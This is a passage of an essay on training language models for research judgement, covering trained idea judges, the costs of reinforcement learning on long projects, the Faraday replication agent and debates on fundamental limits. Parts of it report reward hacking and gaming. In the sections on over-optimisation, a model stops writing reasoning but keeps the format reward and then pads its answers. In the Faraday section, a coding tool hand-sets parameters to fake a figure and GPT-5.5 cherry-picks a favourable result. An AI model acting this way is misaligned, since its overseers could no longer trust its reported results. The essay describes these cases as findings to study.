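Some of the improvement from training may come from learning to answer consistently, because both teams showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses separately each time scores 25%, one that guesses once and sticks to it scores 50%, and one that always picks the first idea scores zero.

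### Size against training

Tong and colleagues come closest to the experiment that would separate the effect of model size from the effect of training. They trained five Qwen2.5 models in the same way to predict which of two papers had more citations, and tested each model before and after training.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| 3 billion | 28.0% | 72.8% |
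| 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.9% |
| 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |

Training mattered more than size over this range. The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat the untrained model more than ten times its size. But size also helped at every step, and the best result came from combining training and size. The 5.3% shows the effect of the scoring rule, since a model can only score that low by favouring one position.

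GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6%, matching the best of the trained judges. So general improvement can replace specific training, at least for predicting citations. GPT-5.4 might also have remembered which papers became famous, because the test papers date from 2024 or earlier. The trained judges can't have relied on memory alone, because training raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 64.7% to 80.9% on papers from 2025, and the gains held for papers that appeared after the models' release.

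The judges' gains also carried over to other fields and measures of success. When Tong and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on computer science, it still improved in mathematics and physics. The model trained on all fields improved from 65.3% to 79.4% at predicting which of two conference submissions had received better reviews. The improvement persisted when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic, which makes it less likely that the judge had only learned to recognise prestige. These results are encouraging for the claim that judgement can be trained, but citations and reviews both measure what researchers like, and a judge can be good at predicting them without knowing which ideas are true.

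### Training a model to propose ideas

An agent needs to generate good ideas as well as recognise them, so Tong and colleagues used their 4-billion-parameter judge to train a generator. The generator reads a paper's title and abstract and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. After training, a 30-billion-parameter generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons judged by a panel of three larger language models.

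When the researchers repeated the training with an untrained judge, the generator still won 73.0% of comparisons. The untrained judge had picked the more cited paper only 58% of the time, so better taste probably explains only part of the improvement. The generator may also have learned to write the kind of abstract that language models like. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

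Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, judged proposals against later papers instead. They took machine-learning papers from 2024, reconstructed the proposal that might have led to each one, and trained models to write such proposals from the research question and a few earlier papers. To score a new proposal, they found the ten most similar papers from 2025, had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well each one matched, and kept the highest rating.

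Training raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.6 to 66.5 out of 100 and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 63.0 to 69.7. The larger model did no better than the smaller one before training, but it gained more than twice as much from training, as the combined claim predicts.

We can learn little from these gains about how well a model chooses questions, because the researchers took each question from the paper whose proposal the model was supposed to anticipate. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 with the question alone, almost the same as with both the question and earlier papers, but only 51.3 with the papers alone. Most of what the model needed was in the question, which a human researcher had already chosen.

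Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with ones reconstructed from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 cases and the reconstructed one in 25, and called the other ten ties. The team also carried out two of the model's proposals with a coding agent's help, and both improved on existing methods. Two successes are encouraging, but too few to tell how often such proposals fail.

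### Do models lack training, or records?

Experienced researchers have seen many experiments fail, and most of those failures never reach the literature. A model might judge research badly because it lacks this information. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, using records of 2,653 real experiments that took about 172,000 GPU-hours. They described proposed changes to a training recipe and asked language models to predict how much each would help. They also put records of earlier experiments in some models' prompts, without changing the models' parameters.

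In one set of pretraining experiments, the rankings by 13 models without records had correlations with the real results of −0.36 to 0.62. With records, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.90, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at low effort raised it to 0.89.

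This is evidence that neither model size nor training is the main obstacle, at least for predictions of this kind. Records from other projects also helped, but less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pretraining projects. The best choice can depend on details of the project. For example, a variant of an optimiser called Muon looked promising from experiments elsewhere but made results worse in a project that already used Muon.

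Every prediction in this study concerned a known score and a change that somebody had already specified. The TabPFN agent could have learned from records of past experiments that its six signals were unlikely to work, but perhaps not what to try instead.

### When people carried the ideas out

The ratings of unexecuted ideas above share a weakness, and *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) shows how serious it can be. The study took research ideas that experts had already scored and randomly assigned 43 of them to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where an idea had come from then scored the finished projects out of 10.

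| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind on all of them. The final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once, but the much larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be. Random errors in the first scores would mostly have cancelled out across 24 ideas, so the reviewers seem to have systematically overrated the AI ideas.

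If those first scores had been the reward, training would have pushed a model towards ideas like Claude's and away from ideas like the experts'. Within each group, the scores before execution were also poor predictors of the scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

A judge trained on experimental results might do better. Wen and colleagues tested one on 33 comparisons between an executed idea from the same line of work and an existing method, and it predicted 21 of the winners. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence. The ideas also came from an old model, and a newer one might write ideas that hold up better or, equally, ideas that are more persuasive.

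### Training hard against an imperfect judge

A judge that is right about nearly everything can still be a dangerous reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a model's ideas are good and score 0.9, while 94.9% are mediocre and score 0.5. The remaining 0.1% are worthless but score 1.0 because they contain something the judge overrates. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each kind of idea by exp(*tR*), where *R* is the judge's score and *t* is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

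| *t* | Judge's average score | Good ideas | Worthless ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 71% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 87% | 13% |
| 50 | 0.97 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

A moderate amount of training makes the model far better, but further training ruins it. This is called over-optimisation. The developer may not notice, because the judge's score rises throughout.

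Mule and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem. They rewarded a model mainly for predicting the better idea and slightly for setting out its reasoning in the right format. Partway through training, the model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the reward for format. The researchers added a penalty for answers under 600 characters, and the model began repeating three or four sentences before giving its answer. Its predictions remained about 73% accurate because the researchers scored them against real results. Training went wrong in the reasoning, which they scored only on its format.

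A research judge has weaknesses that are easier to exploit. Current models used as judges favour proposals that answer the prompt directly, so a generator trained against one could learn to restate the prompt. If the judge were trained on citations, the generator could learn to attach every idea to a popular topic.

Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, as Tong and colleagues did when training their judge and generator. In the example above, this amounts to keeping *t* small. But to find the best value of *t*, they have to know how many of the ideas are really good, and checking a single research idea can take a hundred hours of work. Developers can also retrain the judge on the ideas that fooled it, but they have to identify those ideas first.

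A safer arrangement is to let the judge choose which experiments to run and let the results decide the reward. An idea that fools the judge then wastes one experiment instead of influencing the model's training. Wang and colleagues tested only the selection step, over several rounds, without training the model. When every system could choose 24 experiments, the best improvement found by a judge that started with records from the same project was 15.8% larger than the best found by a judge that started without any. The arrangement still needs a way to score the results, so it works for improving a training recipe but not for deciding whether grokking deserved a study.

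### Could AI reviewers provide the reward?

AI reviewers might help train this judgement, because a finished paper may be easier to judge than an idea. The referees in the shadow evaluations were right to reject both papers. If reviewers can recognise bad research that well, developers could reward agents for papers that pass review.

But a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well, and it would be useless as a reward. We need to know how often a reviewer accepts good papers, and these referees weren't given any.

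Suppose one in 20 of an agent's papers is good and the reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. If it also accepts 60% of the good ones, about 39% of the papers it accepts will be good, up from one in 20. If it accepts only 5% of the good ones, its verdict carries no information. Testing the reviewer only on bad papers would not distinguish these two cases.

There is some reason to worry about even the good AI reviewers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work which found that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. An agent rewarded by such a reviewer could learn to write papers that are correct but contribute little. The agents in the shadow evaluations were already moving in that direction, since they responded to each round of criticism by narrowing their claims.

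AI reviewers may therefore be more useful for penalising faults than for rewarding good work. One reviewer can point out a missing comparison or a number that contradicts the records, and a second can check it. But penalising such faults would not teach an agent which question to ask. To find out whether reviewers can also reward good work, researchers could mix strong, unpublished human-written papers with weak papers, put them all in the same format, and see which ones the reviewers accept.

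## Can models be trained on whole research projects?

Even with a reviewer that recognised good papers as reliably as bad ones, developers would need a model to write thousands of papers for it to review. Reinforcement learning works well on maths problems partly because attempts are quick and cheap. In the shadow evaluations, one attempt lasted six days and came with $3,000 of credit for model use.

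### What the training would cost

Suppose a laboratory collects 1,000 unpublished research questions and has a model make 64 attempts at each. At $3,000 each, the 64,000 attempts cost $192 million. If the laboratory updates the model after every ten questions, it makes 100 updates. Each update has to wait for a new set of six-day attempts, so the whole run takes 600 days.

A leading company could afford this, since the cost is less than a fifth of the billion dollars in Greenblatt's example of spending on training environments. The 600 days are a bigger problem, because by the end the base model would be several generations old and other researchers would have published answers to many of the questions. The cost also doesn't include graphics processors or grading. If an expert took four hours to grade each paper, grading would take about 128 years of full-time work, so AI judges would have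 to do nearly all of it.

A laboratory could relax most of these assumptions. The table changes them one at a time and assumes that an attempt's cost is proportional to its length.

| Change | Cost | Time for 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | $192 million | 600 days |
| Model use at a tenth of the price | $19 million | 600 days |
| 8 attempts per question instead of 64 | $24 million | 600 days |
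| Five updates during each six-day attempt | $192 million | about 125 days |
| One-hour attempts | $1.3 million | about 4 days |

Models could realistically cost less to use, since $3,000 was a customer's budget and both Opus 4.8 agents left more than half of it unspent. But lower prices don't make experiments finish sooner.

Asynchronous updates save time because the laboratory starts new attempts before the old ones have finished, and updates the model whenever enough results have come in. But the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself, which may have made different decisions from the current one. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent this way at the company Inherent and let the older version lag by at most three to six updates. When their training went wrong, a common early sign was a growing difference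 between the version making the attempts and the version being trained.

Shorter attempts save the most time and money, but a model trained on one-hour tasks may not learn to run a six-day project.

### How little one result teaches

If a project can only pass or fail, the most its result can tell the training procedure, on average, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where *p* is the chance of success and one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. This comes to 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely. When success is 1 in 100, it comes to about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and an expected failure is hardly news. At that rate, each bit costs about $37,000, and all 64,000 attempts together provide about 5,200 bits, the storage that a short paragraph of plain text takes up.

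Pretraining provides far more information. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 nats per token is about 2.8 bits, although most of that is detail no model could have predicted.

A finer score, such as the graders' six-point scale, could provide more information, up to 2.6 bits per paper if all six grades were equally likely and the graders made no random errors. The record of an attempt also contains much more than its score. For example, the TabPFN agent's experiments produced evidence about six separate signals, and a pass-or-fail reward uses none of that evidence. These figures are therefore limits on what a model can learn from the reward alone, and a laboratory could help it learn more from each project by having a judge examine how the agent worked.

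### Credit for single decisions

A long project contains hundreds of decisions, and the final score doesn't show which of them mattered. Standard GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Training the TabPFN agent on its strong reject would therefore have discouraged its competent experiments as much as its decision to rule out all internal signals.

These errors average out, but only over many attempts. Suppose that starting over at a certain point raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, and that an agent does so in half of its attempts. After 100 attempts of each kind, the difference of 10 points would be only twice its standard error of 5 points. So it takes about 200 attempts, or $600,000, to be fairly confident that starting over helps. The same attempts also provide evidence about other decisions, but only those that recur in a similar form.

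Falck and colleagues had an AI judge read the record of each attempt and weight every turn (one message or action by the agent) by how much it contributed to the result. The training procedure multiplies each turn's advantage by its weight. They scaled the weights to shift credit between turns without changing the total. For example, if one turn has 100 pieces of text and another has 300, the weights could be 2.5 and 0.5, since 2.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 400. The judge tended to give more weight to turns in the early and middle parts of an attempt, when the agent makes most of the decisions that the rest depends on.

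When the researchers removed the weights late in training, the agent's average reward collapsed after about 50 updates. But this result comes from one run, and the agent had already been through nearly 490 of its 659 updates with equal credit for every turn. Falck and colleagues also mention that another team reported negative results with similar weights. The weights also reflect only the judge's opinion in hindsight. To find out whether a decision caused a failure, a laboratory would have to return to that point, make the other choice and rerun the rest of the project.

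### Training an agent to replicate papers

The agent in that study, Faraday, is the closest thing so far to a model trained on research projects. Falck and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and gave it GPT-5.5 in Codex as a coding tool. Faraday decides what to investigate and how, and the much larger GPT-5.5 does most of the programming.

The researchers made 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, they removed a results figure from a paper and gave the agent an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it. The agent usually had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the paper's claim. The researchers trained Faraday on 242 machine learning tasks and held out 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

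The reward came from a rubric that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then inspected the agent's code, records and results. It scored how closely the agent's figure matched the missing one, whether the results supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment was the right one, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent had been honest. Later in training, the researchers averaged three of these judgements to reduce random error.

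Each update used eight attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of about 53,000 attempts over the whole training run, close to the 64,000 in the illustration. This was practical because each attempt took at most an hour, and at most half an hour for most of the training.

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had practised on and 60% of the held-out ones. Its average on the held-out tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Before this training, Qwen3.6-27B had the same scaffold and coding tool but did worse than all the other agents. Only the training differed, so this is good evidence that the training caused the improvement. Better instructions weren't enough, since automatically rewriting GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds hardly improved its score.

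Some of what Faraday learned looks like research judgement. One task was to reproduce a figure in which a trained network produces a regular on-off signal. When the network failed to learn, the coding tool began setting the network's parameters by hand, which would have produced the right picture without testing anything. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network towards the desired behaviour and then chose a favourable point in training to show.

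Falck and colleagues chose that example from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest. The scores also come from the kind of judge used to reward Faraday in training. On ten tasks where this judge and a simpler one disagreed, the first judge's rankings correlated at only 0.19 with human experts' rankings, though the experts' rankings correlated at only 0.30 with one another. In a second study, experts ranked Faraday first of three in 29 of 41 comparisons, where chance would give about 14. But the researchers had picked cases where the judge put Faraday well ahead, so the study doesn't show that people prefer Faraday's work on average.

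Replicating a paper is also easier than choosing a question, because someone has already found a result worth replicating. Falck and colleagues describe replication as a first step towards original research. It does solve the supply problem, since they estimate that three leading machine-learning conferences could provide 36,000 replication tasks a year. Among that many papers, some results would be wrong, so the judge would need to reward an agent for reporting that a claim doesn't hold up.

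### Rewarding ideas for their results

After their study in which people carried out research ideas, Si and colleagues suggested using experimental results as a reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) then built a system in which an AI model writes and runs the code for each idea. They trained Qwen3-30B to propose ideas for making a small language model learn faster and for improving the method that trains another small model to do maths. An idea's reward depended on how well the resulting model performed, and an idea whose code failed received no reward.

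On the maths problem, the average score of the ideas rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training. The best score in each round went up and down without improving. Even the higher average was below the original method's 48%, partly because failed code counted as zero.

The model had learned to favour simple ideas. In the first round on the other problem, 51 of its 128 ideas either swapped one standard component for another or averaged copies of a model saved at different times. By the last round, 119 did. The model also reasoned for less and less time before answering. Ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail when run, probably because they were more complicated, so the reward favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

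This took a lot of computing power. Each round on this problem used 1,024 graphics processors for up to 25 minutes, so 68 rounds would take up to about 29,000 processor-hours.

A search that left the models' parameters unchanged did much better. Si and colleagues showed a model its earlier ideas and their results, then asked it to combine the successful ones or try something new. Within ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% on the maths problem, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time to train the small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, still far from the human record of 2.1 minutes.

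The failure doesn't rule out training on experimental results, because Si and colleagues used an objective that raises the average result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had much more success on the TriMul problem by favouring the best attempts, though they were trying to solve one problem rather than train a better researcher. Si and colleagues tried three other remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains early on. They didn't test whether their best ideas would work on larger models or other data.

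### Records of reasoning, and written advice

Published papers leave out most of the thinking behind them, so a model could instead learn from records of how scientists reason. Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026), in *COGTRL*, found no such records to train on. They extracted the goal, constraints and method from each of about 5,000 papers and asked GPT-4o to write the reasoning that might have led to each step. The results explain methods that worked but can't show which alternatives the scientists tried and abandoned.

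Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained first to imitate these explanations and then with reinforcement learning. Given a research goal, a model had to write brief reasoning before each step of its method. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the reasoning and the steps, and the reward included a bonus when both were good. In the final tests, other AI models did the judging and gave scores out of 100.

| Model | AI research | Materials science |
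|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 38.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rewarded for steps only | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with reasoning | 52.6 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 52.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, untrained for this task | 63.9 | 62.5 |

The training raised the small model to the level of a model more than twenty times its size, and the gain carried over to materials science, a field not used in training. The reasoning accounted for 4 or 5 points of the improvement, and reinforcement learning on the steps for much of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 still did far better with no special training, so size and general training mattered more than this special training. The small models' average scores on general tests of maths, science and code stayed about the same, whereas imitation alone had lowered them sharply. Four science students preferred the trained models' methods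 in 71% of comparisons, but nobody carried out the methods.

Written rules can give an agent some research experience without any training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, built a scaffold based on how experienced engineers prepare data, train and evaluate models, and keep records. Agents had ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The scaffold raised GPT-5.4's average score from 23.2 to 26.9 and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, from 12.1 to 19.6. Versions of the same small models trained by the companies that made them averaged 51.1.

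The rules helped with method more than with judgement. Agents continued from their best model so far 322 times and went back to the original model only 133 times. Yu and colleagues think the time limit probably explains this, since starting again takes longer. But the shadow-evaluation agents also tended not to start over, and they had days to spare.

### From short tasks to long ones

Training on whole projects would be unnecessary if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. Falck and colleagues think many will carry over. They argue that quickly testing a small version of an idea is a skill that is useful at any scale, and that many human researchers start by replicating other people's results.

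The researchers gave Faraday eight replication tasks, with up to eight hours and eight powerful graphics processors. Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five of them and had a higher average score. In another test, Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks based on published papers that Claude had rewritten to make a new claim or use different data. Five wins out of eight could easily be chance, unlike 19 out of 20. But the researchers never compared the judge's scores with human opinion on either set of tasks, and the agent still knew what result it was supposed to reproduce.

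Eight hours is also close to the longest Faraday can work, because its scaffold keeps the entire record in the model's memory. A six-day project would fill that memory many times over, so the scaffold would have to compress the record and might lose instructions, as in the shadow evaluations.

Short tasks could even teach the wrong habits. An agent with an hour to reproduce a figure does well to pick a small experiment, choose an approach quickly and stick to it. The shadow-evaluation agents did much the same when they had six days, and it ruined their papers. An agent trained on short tasks would need to learn to work differently when it has more time. Falck and colleagues lengthened the tasks from 30 minutes to an hour during training, and a laboratory could continue to a day and then a week. Most of the practice would still be cheap, because only the last stage would need attempts as expensive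 as those in the illustration. A shadow evaluation of the agent before and after each stage would show whether the skill carries over.

### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this approach leads to general ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes companies paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, teaching these skills one by one is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

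People don't need special training for every program they use. Much of research consists of small tasks like one Patel describes, in which a biologist had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building a training procedure for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

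He is unconvinced by the reply that companies need this training only once, to build an automated AI researcher that will then work out how to make models learn like people. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for decades. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' slides, so companies that train models to make such slides must expect models to keep generalising badly.

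That last inference is weak, because a company can sell a model that makes good slides this year even if it expects later models to learn such skills by themselves. The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, which a reader raised in a comment under the essay. Pretraining on a vast range of text gave models common sense that nobody taught them fact by fact. Similarly, teaching models skills one by one, in enough different environments, might produce agents that can work out an unfamiliar job as they go, keeping notes.

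Practice on machine-learning papers improved Faraday's work on papers from other sciences, which gives the reader's view a little support. But every task had the same form, and Patel could reasonably say that the agent had learned one more skill, replicating figures. No public trend for this kind of training is as reliable as the scaling laws for pretraining. Patel cites an estimate by Toby Ord, based on a few published charts, that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

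The reader also suggests that AI systems could make up for slow learning by running many copies. Even if a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it at once, and other copies could build the training environments. The reader admits that this fails for a skill like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight different wars. Research falls in between. Models could practice by replicating plenty of papers, but a field faces only a few decisions about its direction in a decade, and it can take years to learn whether they were right.

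### Taste that goes out of date

Research taste, the feel for which experiments will be informative, may be especially hard to train in advance. Researchers develop it mostly by running experiments and being surprised by the results, and reading about other people's work conveys only part of it. Some habits, such as keeping an open mind and looking for the most informative test, are useful in any field. But experts who change fields usually need time in the new one before they contribute much, and intuitions about a field that moves as fast as AI soon go out of date.

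If this is right, a model that finished a 600-day training run would have learned partly from experiments on methods that researchers no longer used. Its parameters would then stay fixed while the field moved on. Faster training would help, but the laboratory would have to keep retraining the model.

AI systems have an advantage here, because thousands of copies can share what each has learned, while a human expert's experience is hard to pass on. They may also be able to use this shared experience without new training. When Wang and colleagues put records of recent experiments in a model's prompt, its predictions improved far more than they did with extra reasoning. A laboratory could therefore train the general habits once and supply the recent experience as text. Similarly, Falck and colleagues found that a partly trained Faraday that had practised only with a weak coding model as a tool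 did better when they gave it a stronger one. Both results suggest that a laboratory wouldn't have to repeat all of the training each time the field changed, though neither concerns the choice of a new question.

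## Are there limits that neither size nor training would remove?

Retraining a model whenever its field changes makes sense only if some kind of training can supply what models lack. Several researchers doubt that any can. They argue that present models can't invent a theory, can't notice that a problem is badly posed, or can't learn from their own work while doing it.

Some of these claims are compatible with the argument that missing training explains the gap. If the training objective is at fault, developers can change it. If the architecture is at fault, no reward will help, because the network can't do what would be rewarded. If the problem is that a model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, a reward for discovery might help, but developers would also need a way for the model to keep learning.

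### Zahavy's jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), by a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, makes a prominent claim of a fundamental limit. It follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. For example, if a program doubles its input, someone who knows the rule and the input, 3, can deduce the output, 6. Someone who sees that 3 gives 6 and 5 gives 10 can infer the rule by induction. Abduction works backwards from a result to an explanation. Someone who knows the rule and sees the output 8 can guess that the input was 4, but if no known rule fits the output, they may have to invent one.

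Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for inventing explanations. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies only that they can come up with a cause nobody has yet put into words.

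His test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fit almost all the evidence. Experiments had confirmed one of its basic assumptions, that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, to about one part in a billion. Only a small drift in Mercury's orbit didn't fit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan.

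A model that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost nothing to learn from. If the error is *e* and training reduces *e*², each parameter changes in proportion to *e*, so the changes shrink toward zero as the error does. A system that looked for the most compact description of the data might also have gone wrong. In an example with invented figures, Newton's theory takes 100 units to write down and leaves 20 units of data unexplained. Adding Vulcan takes 5 more units and explains the data, for a total of 105. A theory of curved space takes 150, so the system would choose Vulcan.

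Zahavy thinks much of the remaining work could have been done by deduction. A model might notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's assumptions, it could plausibly derive the final equations, perhaps without his long detour. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but wrongly concluded that these didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity and dropped them, which delayed Einstein by two years.

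But Einstein first had to find the assumptions. He arrived at the central one, the equivalence principle, by imagining a person in free fall. Zahavy illustrates it with a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When a passenger lets go of some objects, the floor rises to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are, locally, the same thing. Zahavy believes Einstein could do this because he compared an imagined sensation with one he remembered, whereas a language model has only other people's words.

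His remedy is a world model, which simulates an environment. An agent must be able to act in the simulation, as in Google DeepMind's Genie, so that it can cut the lift's cable and see what happens. Video generators such as Google's Veo are not enough, because they only continue a scene in the most likely way.

Zahavy calls present models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but the world model he proposes is itself a trained network. He is asking for different training data and something to act on, rather than a new architecture. If he is right, neither a larger text model nor a reward for discovery would be enough, though a different kind of training might be. It isn't clear, however, that a simulator would help with the hard part of the jump. Physicists had known for centuries that bodies fall at the same rate. Einstein's contribution was to treat this fact as a principle, and a simulator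 could only have shown him the fact again.

Zahavy also says his remedy is meant for the physical sciences. In AI research, the things under study are already inside a computer. An agent can test whether weight decay matters by switching it off and training the network again, so it already has an environment in which it can act.

### Jumps without a body

Most of Zahavy's critics have attacked the idea that a jump needs bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a public reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. But quantum field theory didn't exist in 1907, and Feynman knew the result he was aiming for, so his derivation doesn't show that anyone could have discovered general relativity that way.

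Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. Classical physics implied that a hot object radiates infinite energy. Planck avoided this result by changing a mathematical assumption, which didn't require him to imagine any sensation. Balani and Panda conclude that models lack something deeper than a body. They argue that keeping a false rule has no physical consequences for a model with fixed parameters, whatever its size, so nothing forces the model to give the rule up.

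This objection is about models not learning during use, but the evidence for it is weak. In the results cited for it, the entropy of a model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, hardly changed as tasks got harder, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. That suggests the model was overconfident, not that it couldn't revise a rule. Planck also suffered no physical consequences from the prediction of infinite radiated energy. He did have measurements of the radiation to match, a kind of error signal that Einstein lacked.

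Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, gives a counterexample from a model that reads both pictures and text. Given a figure from a theory about the lasting effects of gravitational waves, the model proposed that the theory's central mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the equivalence. Farmer sets four conditions for such cases: nobody supplied the connection, the model stated it as an explicit mapping, it had a consequence that others could check, and the checking came after the guess.

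A single success, if it counts as abduction, refutes the claim that no system without a body could ever do this. Farmer doesn't claim that it shows how often models succeed, and he proposes measuring that with a benchmark that uses blinded runs and deliberate decoys. Balani and Panda suggest that the equivalence principle might also have been a recognition that two known structures are the same, though this may seem less impressive than inventing a new one.

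Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested part of the dispute in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* by giving 14 models incomplete mathematical structures whose natural completion was wrong. In the simplest, one arrow leads from a single point to a hidden set, and another leads from the set to a single point. From this alone, the natural guess is that the set has one element. They then tell the model that the set has at most three elements, and that an operation moves at least one of them, puts everything back when done twice, and leaves both arrows unchanged. The element that the first arrow points to can't move, so two others must change places, and the set has three elements.

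Three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the models, only one of 13,300 answers given under such conditions was the natural one. Models can therefore abandon their default when stated conditions rule it out. But the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer, as they acknowledge, and a scientist usually has neither. The TabPFN agent, for example, had to work out for itself which of its assumptions was wrong.

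A more direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and give it the job Einstein had that year, reviewing how the rest of physics fitted with special relativity. If the model came up with the equivalence principle, the claim would be false. A failure would be much weaker evidence, because there might not be enough text from before 1907 to make the model good at physics.

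### Sutton on imitation

Richard Sutton objects to learning by imitation. In a speech that The Decoder reported, he criticised "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output as it runs. An imitator learns from examples of good output, but there are no examples of a result that hasn't been found yet, so a system that makes discoveries has to try things and keep what works.

Imitation can still make a model more accurate than any one of the people it imitates. Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. A model that gives the majority's answer is right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). But on questions that each person gets right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only about 22% of the time. Most experts are often wrong just before a discovery, and in those cases following the majority is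 worse than asking one expert at random.

Sutton exempts systems that can evaluate their attempts. His examples include AlphaProof, which works with proofs that a program can check, and Claude Code, which can run its code and see whether the tests pass. He says such systems have "additional features that make them capable of true creativity and true discovery". The agents in the shadow evaluations also ran experiments and revised their work, so his argument doesn't rule out that they could make discoveries.

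Sutton finds fault with the training objective. A larger model that only imitates still has no basis for choosing a true new idea over a conventional false one, so his argument counts against the view that size alone would be enough. It supports training by trial and evaluation, and is consistent with Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that a different objective made models more original.

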